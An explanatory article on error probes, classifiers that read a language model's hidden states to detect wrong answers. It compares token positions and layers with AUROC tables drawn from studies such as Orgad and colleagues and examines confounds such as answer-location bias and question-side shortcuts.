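# Token position and layer choice in probes that detect a language model's errors

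## What is an error probe, and what must be chosen to build one?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text in small pieces, one after another, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. An error probe is a small classifier that estimates whether an answer is wrong from numbers the model computed while producing it. Once trained, the probe works without a search engine or a reference answer, but it requires access to the model's internals, so people who can reach a model only through a chat window can't use one.

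A model produces hundreds of vectors of such numbers for a single answer, and most probes read only one. Whoever builds a probe must therefore choose a token position and a layer, and the probe's accuracy depends on both.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models handle text as tokens, which are word-pieces, often three or four characters long (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). In an example from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for the capital of Connecticut, and the model responds "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Models split words differently. Suppose that this one splits "Hartford" into "Hart" and "ford", and that the whole response is twenty tokens long. The twentieth is the end-of-sequence token, a special token that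 ends the output.

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. The vector for token $t$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_{l,t}$. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studies two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, which both have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

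Layers also move information between tokens, through a step known as attention. In these models attention is causal: a token's vector can take in information from that token and from the ones before it, never from later ones. In symbols,

$$h_{l,t} = F_l\,(h_{l-1,1},\, h_{l-1,2},\, \dots,\, h_{l-1,t}),$$

where $F_l$ stands for everything layer $l$ does. This one restriction settles what a probe could possibly find at each position. The hidden states at "is" feed the model's choice of "Hart", so they may already lean towards Hartford, but the model has not yet committed itself to the name. At "ford" the whole name is in view. At the last token of the question there is no answer yet, so if the model responds "Hartford" on one run and "New Haven" on the next, the hidden states there are identical for both.

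The positions that matter most are the exact answer tokens, which Orgad and colleagues define as those whose modification changes whether the answer is correct, whatever text comes afterwards. For example, replacing "Hartford" with "New Haven" makes a correct answer wrong, but replacing "iconic" with "old" does not.

| Position | Token in the example | What its hidden states can draw on |
|---|---|---|
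| End of question | last token of the prompt | the question alone |
| First exact answer token | "Hart" (token 6) | the question and the response as far as "Hart" |
| Last exact answer token | "ford" (token 7) | the above and the rest of the name |
| Token after the answer | the comma (token 8) | the above and the comma |
| Last generated token | end-of-sequence mark (token 20) | the question and the entire response |

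A chat model's prompt usually has formatting tokens after the user's question mark, and the end-of-question position is then the last of those tokens. Papers also disagree about where an output ends. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, read the token just before the end-of-sequence mark and call it the "second last token", while other work would call it the last token of the answer. In the example, the end-of-sequence mark counts as token 20.

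### Building the probe

Building an error probe starts with questions that have known answers. Orgad and colleagues used ten datasets, covering trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and other tasks. From each dataset that was large enough, they took 10,000 questions for training and another 10,000 for testing. They put the questions to four models of seven or eight billion parameters, with no limit on response length, and always took the most probable next token.

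The next step is to mark each response as correct or incorrect. For most datasets, Orgad and colleagues counted a response as correct if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative, and they left out refusals. These marks are the probe's training labels, so a sloppy marking rule produces a probe that predicts the rule's mistakes along with the model's.

The hidden states must then be saved. The usual shortcut is to run the prompt and finished response through the model again in a single pass and save the vectors along the way, as *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) does in its study of questions that mix Hindi and English. This pass reproduces the original hidden states, apart from rounding, because causal attention prevents later tokens from altering the states of earlier ones. For Mistral-7B, the study saved 33 vectors per position, one for the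 embedding and one for each of the 32 layers.

With the vectors and labels in hand, the builder fixes one layer $l$ and one position $t$ and fits a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_{l,t} + b)}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means finding the weights that minimise

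$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The last term penalises large weights, because with 4,096 of them a classifier can otherwise fit accidents of its training set. (Orgad and colleagues label correct answers 1 instead, which only flips the signs.) For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers the finished probe has 4,097 adjustable values, against billions in the model it monitors.

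Azaria and Mitchell used a more complex probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, which might simply memorise its training examples. To check, they shuffled the true and false labels at random. Accuracy on the training data was 86.4% with the real labels and 62.5% with the shuffled ones, so the classifier had mostly learned a pattern in the hidden states rather than memorised individual examples.

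The last step is to score the probe on questions it has never seen. Careful builders split their questions into three sets: one for fitting the weights, one for choosing among layers or positions, and one for the final score. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) explain why the third set is needed. They report accuracy at the layer that did best on their validation data, and they treat the accuracy of the layer that did best on the test data as an upper bound, because choosing that layer requires the test labels.

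### Scoring with AUROC

Most papers in this field report a probe's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

Suppose a probe gives these scores to six answers about state capitals:

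| State | Model's answer | Mark | Probe's score for "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | New York City | wrong | 0.90 |
| Nevada | Carson City | correct | 0.70 |
| Illinois | Chicago | wrong | 0.60 |
| Ohio | Columbus | correct | 0.40 |
| Oregon | Portland | wrong | 0.30 |
| Connecticut | Hartford | correct | 0.10 |

Three wrong and three correct answers make nine pairs. New York City outranks all three correct answers, which gives 3. Chicago outranks Columbus and Hartford but not Carson City, which gives 2. Portland outranks only Hartford, which gives 1. The AUROC is $6/9$, or about 0.67. In general, for $n_w$ wrong answers, $n_c$ correct ones and scores $s$,

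$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_w\, n_c} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{correct}} \Big( \mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j] \Big),$$

so a tie counts as half.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table changes what the probabilities mean but leaves the AUROC at 0.67. This makes it easy to compare detectors that use different scales, but a high AUROC does not guarantee that answers with a score of 0.9 are wrong 90% of the time. The AUROC here is also pooled, because the six answers belong to six different questions. A detector can raise its pooled AUROC just by telling hard questions from easy ones. A within-question AUROC removes this advantage by comparing only answers to the same question.

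### The rival detectors

The same calculation can be applied to any score that rises as an answer becomes more doubtful. Researchers usually compare error probes with four kinds of baseline, none of which involves training a classifier on hidden states.

A token-probability score comes from the probabilities, or the raw values behind them (logits), that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. One common version is the mean over the $N$ tokens of the response,

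$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid Q,\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $Q$ is the question and $y_i$ the $i$-th token; another takes the minimum. If "Hart" had a probability of 0.30 and the other nineteen tokens 0.95 each, the mean would be a comfortable 0.92 and the minimum 0.30.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to the "True" option when it is shown a question with its own proposed answer and asked whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. In a stronger variant, the prompt also lists several other answers the model sampled for the same question, so two papers that both report P(True) may have given the model different amounts of information.

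Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states in words or as a number. Unlike P(True), the score is the text the model writes, not the probability behind it. Kadavath and colleagues also tried asking the model how confidently it could answer a question, with responses from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and did not pursue it further.

A sampling baseline generates several answers to one question and measures how far they agree. The best-known is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced. It groups answers that mean the same thing, treating two answers as equivalent if each implies the other in the context of the question, and then computes

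$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question and $P(c \mid x)$ the total probability of all answers with meaning $c$. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with three answers about the capital of France: "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three separate strings they have an entropy of 0.94; with the two Paris answers merged it falls to 0.33.

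A simpler, discrete version replaces the probabilities with counts. If seven of ten sampled answers name Hartford, two New Haven and one Bridgeport, the discrete semantic entropy is about 0.80, and if all ten agree it is zero. Farquhar and colleagues built the method to catch arbitrary errors, and it misses consistent ones because the entropy is also zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Kossen and colleagues estimate that sampling takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

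### One answer, 640 probes

With 32 layers and 20 response tokens, the Hartford answer has 640 hidden states, and each could be the input to a different probe. Including the end-of-question position and the embedding raises the total to 33 times 21, or 693. Both counts assume that a probe reads just one of these vectors. Ribeiro and colleagues also tried averaging the hidden states over the whole response, and *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tests probes that join the states of several tokens or read the whole sequence of tokens from the start of the code to the end of the response.

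Early work narrowed the choice of token and layer by convention. Azaria and Mitchell compared five of the 32 layers but read only the final word of each statement, and left the other words to future work. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on the model to predict whether it would be able to answer a question, and read it at the question's last token. They also retrained the whole model, so this was more than a probe. Most later studies used one of these two positions, the end of the answer or the end of the prompt. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the usual reason for choosing the end of the answer, which is that the last token can attend to everything before it. But the vector at that token has a fixed length, and it may not keep the information that bears on correctness.

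Later work still uses these conventions. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) includes, as a comparison method, a probe fixed at the last answer token and the last layer. *LUMOS* (2026) also uses the final token but picks the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out data. The code-generation study fixes the layer at the last one and varies the token. All of these are error probes by the recipe above, and a results table could label any of them simply "probe". Orgad and colleagues instead trained probes at every layer and at each token from the end of the question to the end of the response. This search led them to report the strongest signal at the exact answer tokens, a position that neither convention covers.

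## How strong is the evidence that the signal peaks at the answer itself?

Most of the evidence comes from a single set of experiments. Orgad and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and a version of each that was trained further to follow instructions. For each token position, they used the layer that did best on validation data, so that differences in the best layer wouldn't skew the comparison. On average, probes did considerably better at the exact answer tokens than at other positions. However, the size of this advantage varies widely between tasks, and the procedure for locating the answers treated correct and wrong ones differently.

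These experiments probe the output of each layer's multilayer perceptron, a small network that runs as the layer's last step, rather than the full hidden state. In preliminary tests, Orgad and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

### The map over layers and tokens

Orgad and colleagues plotted AUROC across layers and tokens as a heatmap. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the scores are high immediately after the prompt. They fall as the model begins its response, peak at the exact answer tokens, and rise again towards the end of the response but stay below that peak. Scores are usually highest in the middle and later layers.

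In the Hartford example, a probe would do fairly well at the end of the question, worse over "The capital of Connecticut is", best at "Hart" and "ford", and moderately well at the end of the response. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the probe's early success reflects the model's general ability to answer the question, since the model hasn't generated an answer yet. They report the same pattern for nearly all of their datasets and models.

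A heatmap shows the overall pattern, but the size of the differences is easier to judge from the tabulated scores, which include their spread over random seeds and resampled test sets. The spread is mostly below 0.01 but reaches about 0.03 on the arithmetic dataset, which has only about 650 test problems.

### Average scores by position

Orgad and colleagues compare the exact answer tokens with three conventional positions: the end of the question, the last generated token and the token before it. Their definition of the last generated token does not mention the end-of-sequence mark. Averaging their published AUROC values over the ten datasets gives these means:

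| Model | End of question | Token before last | Last generated token | Best of these three, chosen per dataset | Last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.830 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.797 | 0.870 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.739 | 0.742 | 0.768 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.744 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.792 | 0.858 |

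Moving the probe from the last generated token to the last exact answer token raises the mean score by 0.08 to 0.10. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model in the published heatmap, the mean rises from 0.77 to 0.87.

The column for the best of the three positions is a tougher comparison because it uses whichever position scored highest on each dataset's test set, which nobody could know in advance. The exact answer token still leads by about 0.07 for three of the models and by 0.03 for base Mistral-7B.

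The exact answer column has a slight advantage of its own, because Orgad and colleagues tried four tokens in and around the answer and reported results for the last exact answer token in their main table. That choice can't explain a gap of 0.07, since the token after the answer scores nearly as well.

The best conventional position depends on the model. The token before last has the highest mean for both Mistral models, and the last generated token has the highest for both Llama models. A researcher who chose a conventional position after testing a single model could easily choose a poor one for the next.

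### Tasks with large and small gains

The results behind the averages vary widely. Each cell below gives the AUROC at the best conventional position, then at the last exact answer token.

| Dataset | Task | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | arithmetic word problems | 0.83 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.92 | 0.83 → 0.96 | 0.82 → 0.95 |
| HotpotQA with documents | multi-step questions, sources supplied | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.77 | 0.69 → 0.76 |
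| Winobias | which of two professions a pronoun refers to | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.85 → 0.92 | 0.77 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.93 |
| Winogrande | which of two things a pronoun refers to | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.59 → 0.65 | 0.69 → 0.78 |
| TriviaQA | trivia from memory | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.81 → 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | multi-step questions from memory | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.83 |
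| NLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.88 → 0.84 | 0.87 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.79 → 0.91 |
| Natural Questions with documents | search queries, sources supplied | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.66 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.78 |
| IMDB | whether a film review is positive | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.87 → 0.96 |
| Movies | which actor played a given role | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.82 → 0.85 |

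The exact answer token scores higher in 35 of the 40 comparisons, ties in two and scores lower in three. In 12 of the 40, the gain is 0.02 or less. The improvement is largest on the arithmetic problems, where it is at least 0.13 for every model, far more than the spread between seeds.

The exact answer token loses to another position in three cases, all with base models. On Movies, it scores slightly below the last generated token for both Mistral-7B (0.78 against 0.79) and Llama 3 8B (0.80 against 0.82). On NLI with Mistral-7B, it scores 0.84 against 0.88 for the end of the question, where the model has not yet generated any of the answer. Position makes almost no difference for base Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the most familiar of these benchmarks. The last generated token scores 0.83 there and the last exact answer token 0.84, so a test of only that model and dataset would have suggested that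 position hardly matters.

On IMDB, probing at the answer could add little, because a conventional position already scores 0.95 or more for three of the models. The positions may also coincide on this dataset, where Orgad and colleagues gave the models one worked example to make them use the permitted labels. For base Mistral-7B, the token before last and the last exact answer token have identical scores and spreads, as do the last generated token and the token after the answer. This is probably because the model wrote a label and one closing token, so each pair of names refers to a single token.

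When responses are this short, the comparison is effectively between neighbouring tokens, and moving the probe by one token can change its AUROC a lot. For base Mistral-7B on IMDB, the AUROC is 0.85 at the last generated token and 0.95 at the one before it. The same move raises the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.84 on Winobias, and from 0.51, which is chance, to 0.66 on Winogrande. Over all ten datasets, probing one token before the last gives this model more than half of the improvement that probing the exact answer token gives. For this model, then, part of the apparent benefit of finding the answer comes from avoiding the last token.

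### First, last or following token

Orgad and colleagues probed the token before each answer, the answer's first and last tokens, and the token after the answer. The last answer token outperformed the first answer token and the token before the answer. The token after the answer performed about as well as the last answer token, averaging 0.862 over the ten datasets compared with 0.870 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and 0.823 compared with 0.838 for Llama 3 8B.

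On Movies, the token after the answer scores 0.01 or 0.02 higher than the answer itself for all four models, which turns Mistral-7B's narrow loss into a narrow win. But on Winogrande with Llama 3 8B, it scores lower, at 0.57 compared with 0.65. The peak is therefore best understood as a small region that starts within the answer and can extend just beyond it.

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) seems to contradict this. It finds that, across models, the first token of a hallucinated passage carries a stronger signal than the tokens after it. However, its signal is the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely probability is spread over possible next tokens. Entropy is high when the model has to choose a name and low once the first token of the name has nearly determined the rest. A hidden state at the last token, by contrast, can contain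 information about the whole name. Both findings can therefore be true, because the best token for a probe may not be the best token for a score based on output probabilities.

### How the answers were located

Orgad and colleagues had to find the exact answer tokens in thousands of free-form responses before they could probe them. They used a procedure that depended on the task, and applied their formal definition of these tokens only in manual checks.

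When the set of possible answers was finite, they used simple rules to locate the answer. For open-ended questions, they searched the response for the reference answer and used its location if they found it. Otherwise, they gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the question, the response, and a few worked examples, and asked it to copy out the short answer. They tried up to five times and checked that the copied text appeared in the response. If every attempt failed, they dropped the question so that a missing answer could not become a sign that the response was wrong.

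On open-ended questions, a string search located most of the correct answers and a language model located most of the wrong ones. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could have extracted every answer, and say they chose the mixed procedure for efficiency. They do not test whether using two methods affects the scores.

Using two methods to locate the answer could inflate the probe's score at that position if the methods tend to stop at different places. If the reference answer is "Hartford", the search always ends at "ford". For a response that names New Haven, the extracting model might return "New Haven, Connecticut", and the probe would then read the hidden state at "Connecticut". If this happened often, the probe could learn that a state name at the chosen position means a wrong answer, and it would reach a high AUROC without detecting anything about truth. The conventional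 positions avoid this problem because their location does not depend on the reference answer. The bias would therefore favour the answer position, which is the one that scored highest. This is an inference from the procedure, and nobody has shown that it happened.

The grading rule could add to this problem, because most datasets used the same kind of string match to decide whether an answer was correct. A correct answer in unexpected wording would count as wrong and also go to the extracting model, so grading errors and differences in location would tend to occur together.

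Orgad and colleagues tested answer extraction on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with each of the four models extracting answers from its own responses. The success rate was 99% for both base models, 96% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 95% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Extraction by a language model is therefore workable, but the rates are not given separately for correct and wrong answers, and an extraction can succeed while including an extra word.

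A short calculation shows how large the bias would have to be. Suppose that the probe's true AUROC is $A$, and that a fraction $f$ of the wrong answers have a location so distinctive that the probe ranks them above every correct answer. The measured value becomes

$$A' = (1-f)\,A + f.$$

For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the mean AUROC at the best conventional positions is $A = 0.797$. If a clue perfectly identified 5% of the wrong answers, the AUROC would rise only to 0.807. To reach the observed 0.870, the clue would have to identify about 36% of them, and an imperfect clue would have to be present in even more. Occasional extraction errors can't produce an effect that large. A systematic difference in where the two methods stop might, but it would have to affect a large share of the answers.

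Winobias, Winogrande, NLI and IMDB have short, closed lists of answers, so rules can locate correct and wrong answers in the same way. If the gain came from locating correct and wrong answers differently, it should be small on these four datasets. Averaged over the four models, the lead over the best conventional position is 0.051 on these datasets and 0.048 on the five factual question sets (TriviaQA, Movies, Natural Questions and both versions of HotpotQA). This is fairly good evidence against location bias as the main cause.

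But when a model picks from a closed list, the answer token identifies the option it picked. If the model errs more often when it picks "neutral", for example, a probe can score well by detecting that word. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such clues, including answer length and style. They appended "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the appended word was right. They balanced the four combinations of correct or incorrect answer with "True" or "False", so the answer alone could not predict the label.

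Bhandari and colleagues compared the balanced probe with an ordinary one, trained on correct and wrong labels and read at the end of the answer. On TriviaQA, the dataset used for training, the ordinary probe did better for two of three models, including Gemma-2-2b, where it scored 0.77 against 0.76. On two datasets that neither probe had seen, the balanced probe did better in five of six comparisons, including 0.74 against 0.65 for Gemma on HaluEval. This fits the idea that ordinary probes rely on features peculiar to their training set. But Bhandari and colleagues point out that the two probes also read different tokens, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of position. Their study also doesn't establish how much these features contribute at the exact answer tokens.

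A cleaner test of location bias would use the same method to find every answer, then compare positions. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) took the first of these steps in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. They had GPT-4o extract the short answer from every response, explicitly telling it to do so whether or not the answer was correct, and a manual check found it 96.6% accurate on exact answer tokens. Probes at the last exact answer token still worked well. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.82 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 in Orgad and colleagues' study. The individual gaps mean little because the studies differ in training-set size, among other things, but the signal clearly remains under uniform extraction.

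Luo and colleagues also varied the position, probing the final token of the response, the token just before the exact answer and the last exact answer token, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. They report consistent trends across these settings, but the trends concern how far a probe's output depends on information flowing from the question to the answer. They do not publish AUROC by position, and they cite the earlier work for the claim that the exact answer tokens are best.

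### Later tests on other models and detectors

Several later studies address parts of the claim, and two of them compare reading one token with averaging over many. Yocam, Vaidyan and Wang (2026), in *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models*, gave four models, from 125 million to 8 billion parameters, texts made up of a question followed by an answer. For every model, a probe on the last token beat a probe on the average of all tokens, by between 0.04 and 0.24. This supports the view that averaging dilutes the signal. But because each text ends with the answer, the result can't show whether the last token did better because it ended the answer or because it ended the text.

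*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes that detect concepts in a text rather than errors. Reading the last token was significantly better than pooling over tokens in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. That setting has no answer to locate, so the advantage of a single well-placed token is not limited to error detection.

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, compared fixed positions with a detector that learns which tokens to use. They tested LLaMA-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo on TriviaQA and on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The mean AUROC over the four combinations of model and dataset was 0.817 for the first generated token, 0.828 for the token before last, 0.848 for the last token and 0.866 for the learned choice.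 The detector selects tokens in or near the exact answer, which agrees with the heatmap.

However, the gain over the last token is only about 0.02, whereas Orgad and colleagues found a gain of 0.14 for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA. The differences in the newer comparison are probably smaller for two reasons. The responses averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so the end was never far from the answer. Niu and colleagues had also scaled the hidden states by a measure of agreement among several sampled answers, which gave every position some of the same information. They did not test the exact answer tokens as a fixed position, and they object that extracting the answer makes a detector depend on the ability of the extracting model. In all four of their comparisons, the last token beat the token before it, which conflicts with the older study, where the token before last had the higher mean for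 both Mistral models.

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* provides indirect evidence that the signal peaks at the answer. It uses the last token of the first sentence, on the grounds that models often state their answer early, and reports a higher average AUROC there than at the last generated token. This suggests that being closer to the answer helps, but the end of the first sentence only approximates the answer's position, so the result doesn't show where the signal peaks.

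Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, applied a different kind of detector to single tokens in three example responses. Its input is a score for each layer that measures how closely the change in a hidden state follows the model's attention pattern. Normally, these scores are averaged over all tokens of a response before the detector uses them. Low outputs indicate a hallucination. In a wrong response about the Vietnam War draft, "Vietnam" received 0.19 while "The" received 0.98. In a wrong answer of "18.5 hectares", the unit received 0.04.

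The examples also include clear misses. The digit "8" in the wrong number scored 0.99, and a blank token in a correct response that named the Cree scored 0.06. Zhang and colleagues conclude that single-token detection works for key answer tokens but is unreliable for common ones. Three chosen examples can illustrate this pattern but can't establish how often it occurs, particularly with a detector trained on averages.

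The curve in *DRIFT* (2026) has a different shape. *DRIFT* trained a detector on the question and the complete answer, then tested it with only the first part of the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, whose answers involve several steps of reasoning, AUROC rose steadily as more of the answer became available, gaining 4.9 points between 5% and 100%. But this detector uses all the answer tokens so far, while each probe in the heatmap uses only one. A detector that accumulates evidence can keep improving even if most of the evidence is in a few tokens, so the steady rise does not contradict a local peak.

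None of these studies repeats the central comparison, which probes the same free-form responses at the exact answer tokens and at all three conventional positions. Several lines of evidence support the broad claim that the signal is stronger at or near the answer, but the specific gain of 0.08 to 0.10 over the last generated token comes only from one team's experiments with four models of seven or eight billion parameters.

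Even the ranking of the conventional positions is unsettled. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* tests both the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer because earlier studies disagree about which is more informative. The ranking also varies within the figures from Orgad and colleagues, where the end-of-question position beats the last generated token in 12 of the 40 comparisons, ties in three and loses in 25.

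## How much can be read before the answer is written?

Orgad and colleagues' probes at the end of the question had a mean AUROC between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on the model. The question alone can therefore be enough to predict an error. Some questions are hard for nearly every model because they concern an obscure person or need several steps, and the wording often shows this. Others are hard for one model because it never learned the fact. A classifier that reads only the text could detect the first kind, so access to hidden states helps only if the probe also detects the second.

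### Probes that see only the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, put questions to six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, recorded one answer to each, and saved the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Their probe is simpler than a logistic regression. It takes the average hidden state for questions the model answered correctly, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and for those it answered incorrectly, $\mu_{\text{false}}$, and scores a new question by where it falls along the line between them:

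$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{true}} + \mu_{\text{false}}).$$

A high score predicts a correct answer. The method needs little data: 2,560 trivia questions worked as well as the full 48,540.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe only on TriviaQA and tested it on TriviaQA and five other datasets. For comparison, they trained a text-only classifier, a logistic regression on question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. It learns which questions a given model gets wrong without using that model's hidden states. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

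| Test dataset | Example or task | Probe | Text-only classifier | Models for which the probe leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | general trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 1 of 6 |
| Notable People | a person's year of birth | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 6 of 6 |
| Cities | "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 6 of 6 |
| Medals | which country won an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 5 of 6 |
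| Arithmetic | "What is 5 plus 2?" | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 6 of 6 |
| GSM8K | mathematical word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 2 of 6 |

On TriviaQA, the dataset used for training, the text-only classifier does better than the probe for five of the six models. A version built from decision trees does better for all six, with AUROC between 0.83 and 0.90. A classifier can therefore match the probe's score on this dataset without using hidden states. The comparison is a little unfair to hidden states, though, because the probe is only a difference between two averages, while the text-only classifier is fully fitted. A better probe might close the gap.

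Results on the other knowledge datasets favour the probe. The text-only classifier loses much of its accuracy when the topic changes, whereas the probe performs about as well on Cities as on trivia. The probe must therefore rely on something more general than which topics a model tends to get wrong in TriviaQA. Familiarity is a likely candidate. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, the probe gave the highest scores to those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Questions to which a model responded "I don't know" usually scored lower than those it tried to answer and got wrong.

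But a familiar name does not guarantee a correct answer. Mistral gave A. A. Milne's year of birth as 1892 instead of 1882, which was among the highest-scoring wrong answers.

The probe trained on trivia performs close to chance on the word problems in GSM8K, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe as a failure to generalise to mathematical reasoning. However, the same probe does well on simple arithmetic. When the team trained the probe on GSM8K itself, it classified 65% to 67% of questions correctly, where chance appears to be 50%. When trained on trivia but read from the layer that suits GSM8K best, it reached an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.68. The failure is mostly one of transfer from trivia, though the signal is weak even for a probe trained on GSM8K. A weak signal makes sense if success on a word problem depends largely on steps the model has yet to write.

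### Clues in questions and datasets

A text-only classifier can do well on a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several. If a model is good at science and poor at history, the subject alone predicts errors. A question with two possible answers is easy to guess. Some answer keys are also incomplete. One lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that names another of his fields is marked wrong.

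Seo and colleagues measured the combined effect with sBERT, a text encoder whose 22.7 million parameters are too few to store much factual knowledge. A classifier given only sBERT's embedding of the question predicted whether Llama 3 8B Instruct would answer correctly, with AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. They then removed some of the clues and compared this classifier with a probe on Llama's own hidden states, read where the answer begins.

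| Dataset and change | Text-only classifier | Hidden-state probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, different subjects in training and test | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| HotpotQA, without two-option questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

Both scores fall, but the text-only classifier's falls more, so the probe's lead grows. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about what Llama knows. It is equally good evidence that the AUROC of 0.89 on the original ParaRel overstates how much they contain. The size of the drop on ParaRel is harder to interpret, because unfamiliar subjects make the task harder for any trained classifier, whether or not it relied on shortcuts.

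When a benchmark combines several tasks, the type of task is itself a crude clue to whether a response will contain errors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines RAGTruth, a benchmark in which models answer questions from supplied passages, summarise documents, or turn structured data into prose. For LLaMA-2 7B, 86% of the data-to-text responses contain hallucinations, against 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else scores an AUROC of 0.71. Published detectors, including Azaria and Mitchell's probe and one trained to predict semantic entropy, score 0.70 to 0.75.

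The detector ReDeEP has an overall AUROC of 0.73, but only 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. Data-to-text prompts contain JSON, and a linear probe on the last token's hidden state identified them perfectly. Any classifier trained on the mixture of tasks could use this clue, though Dubanowska and colleagues didn't show that every detector does.

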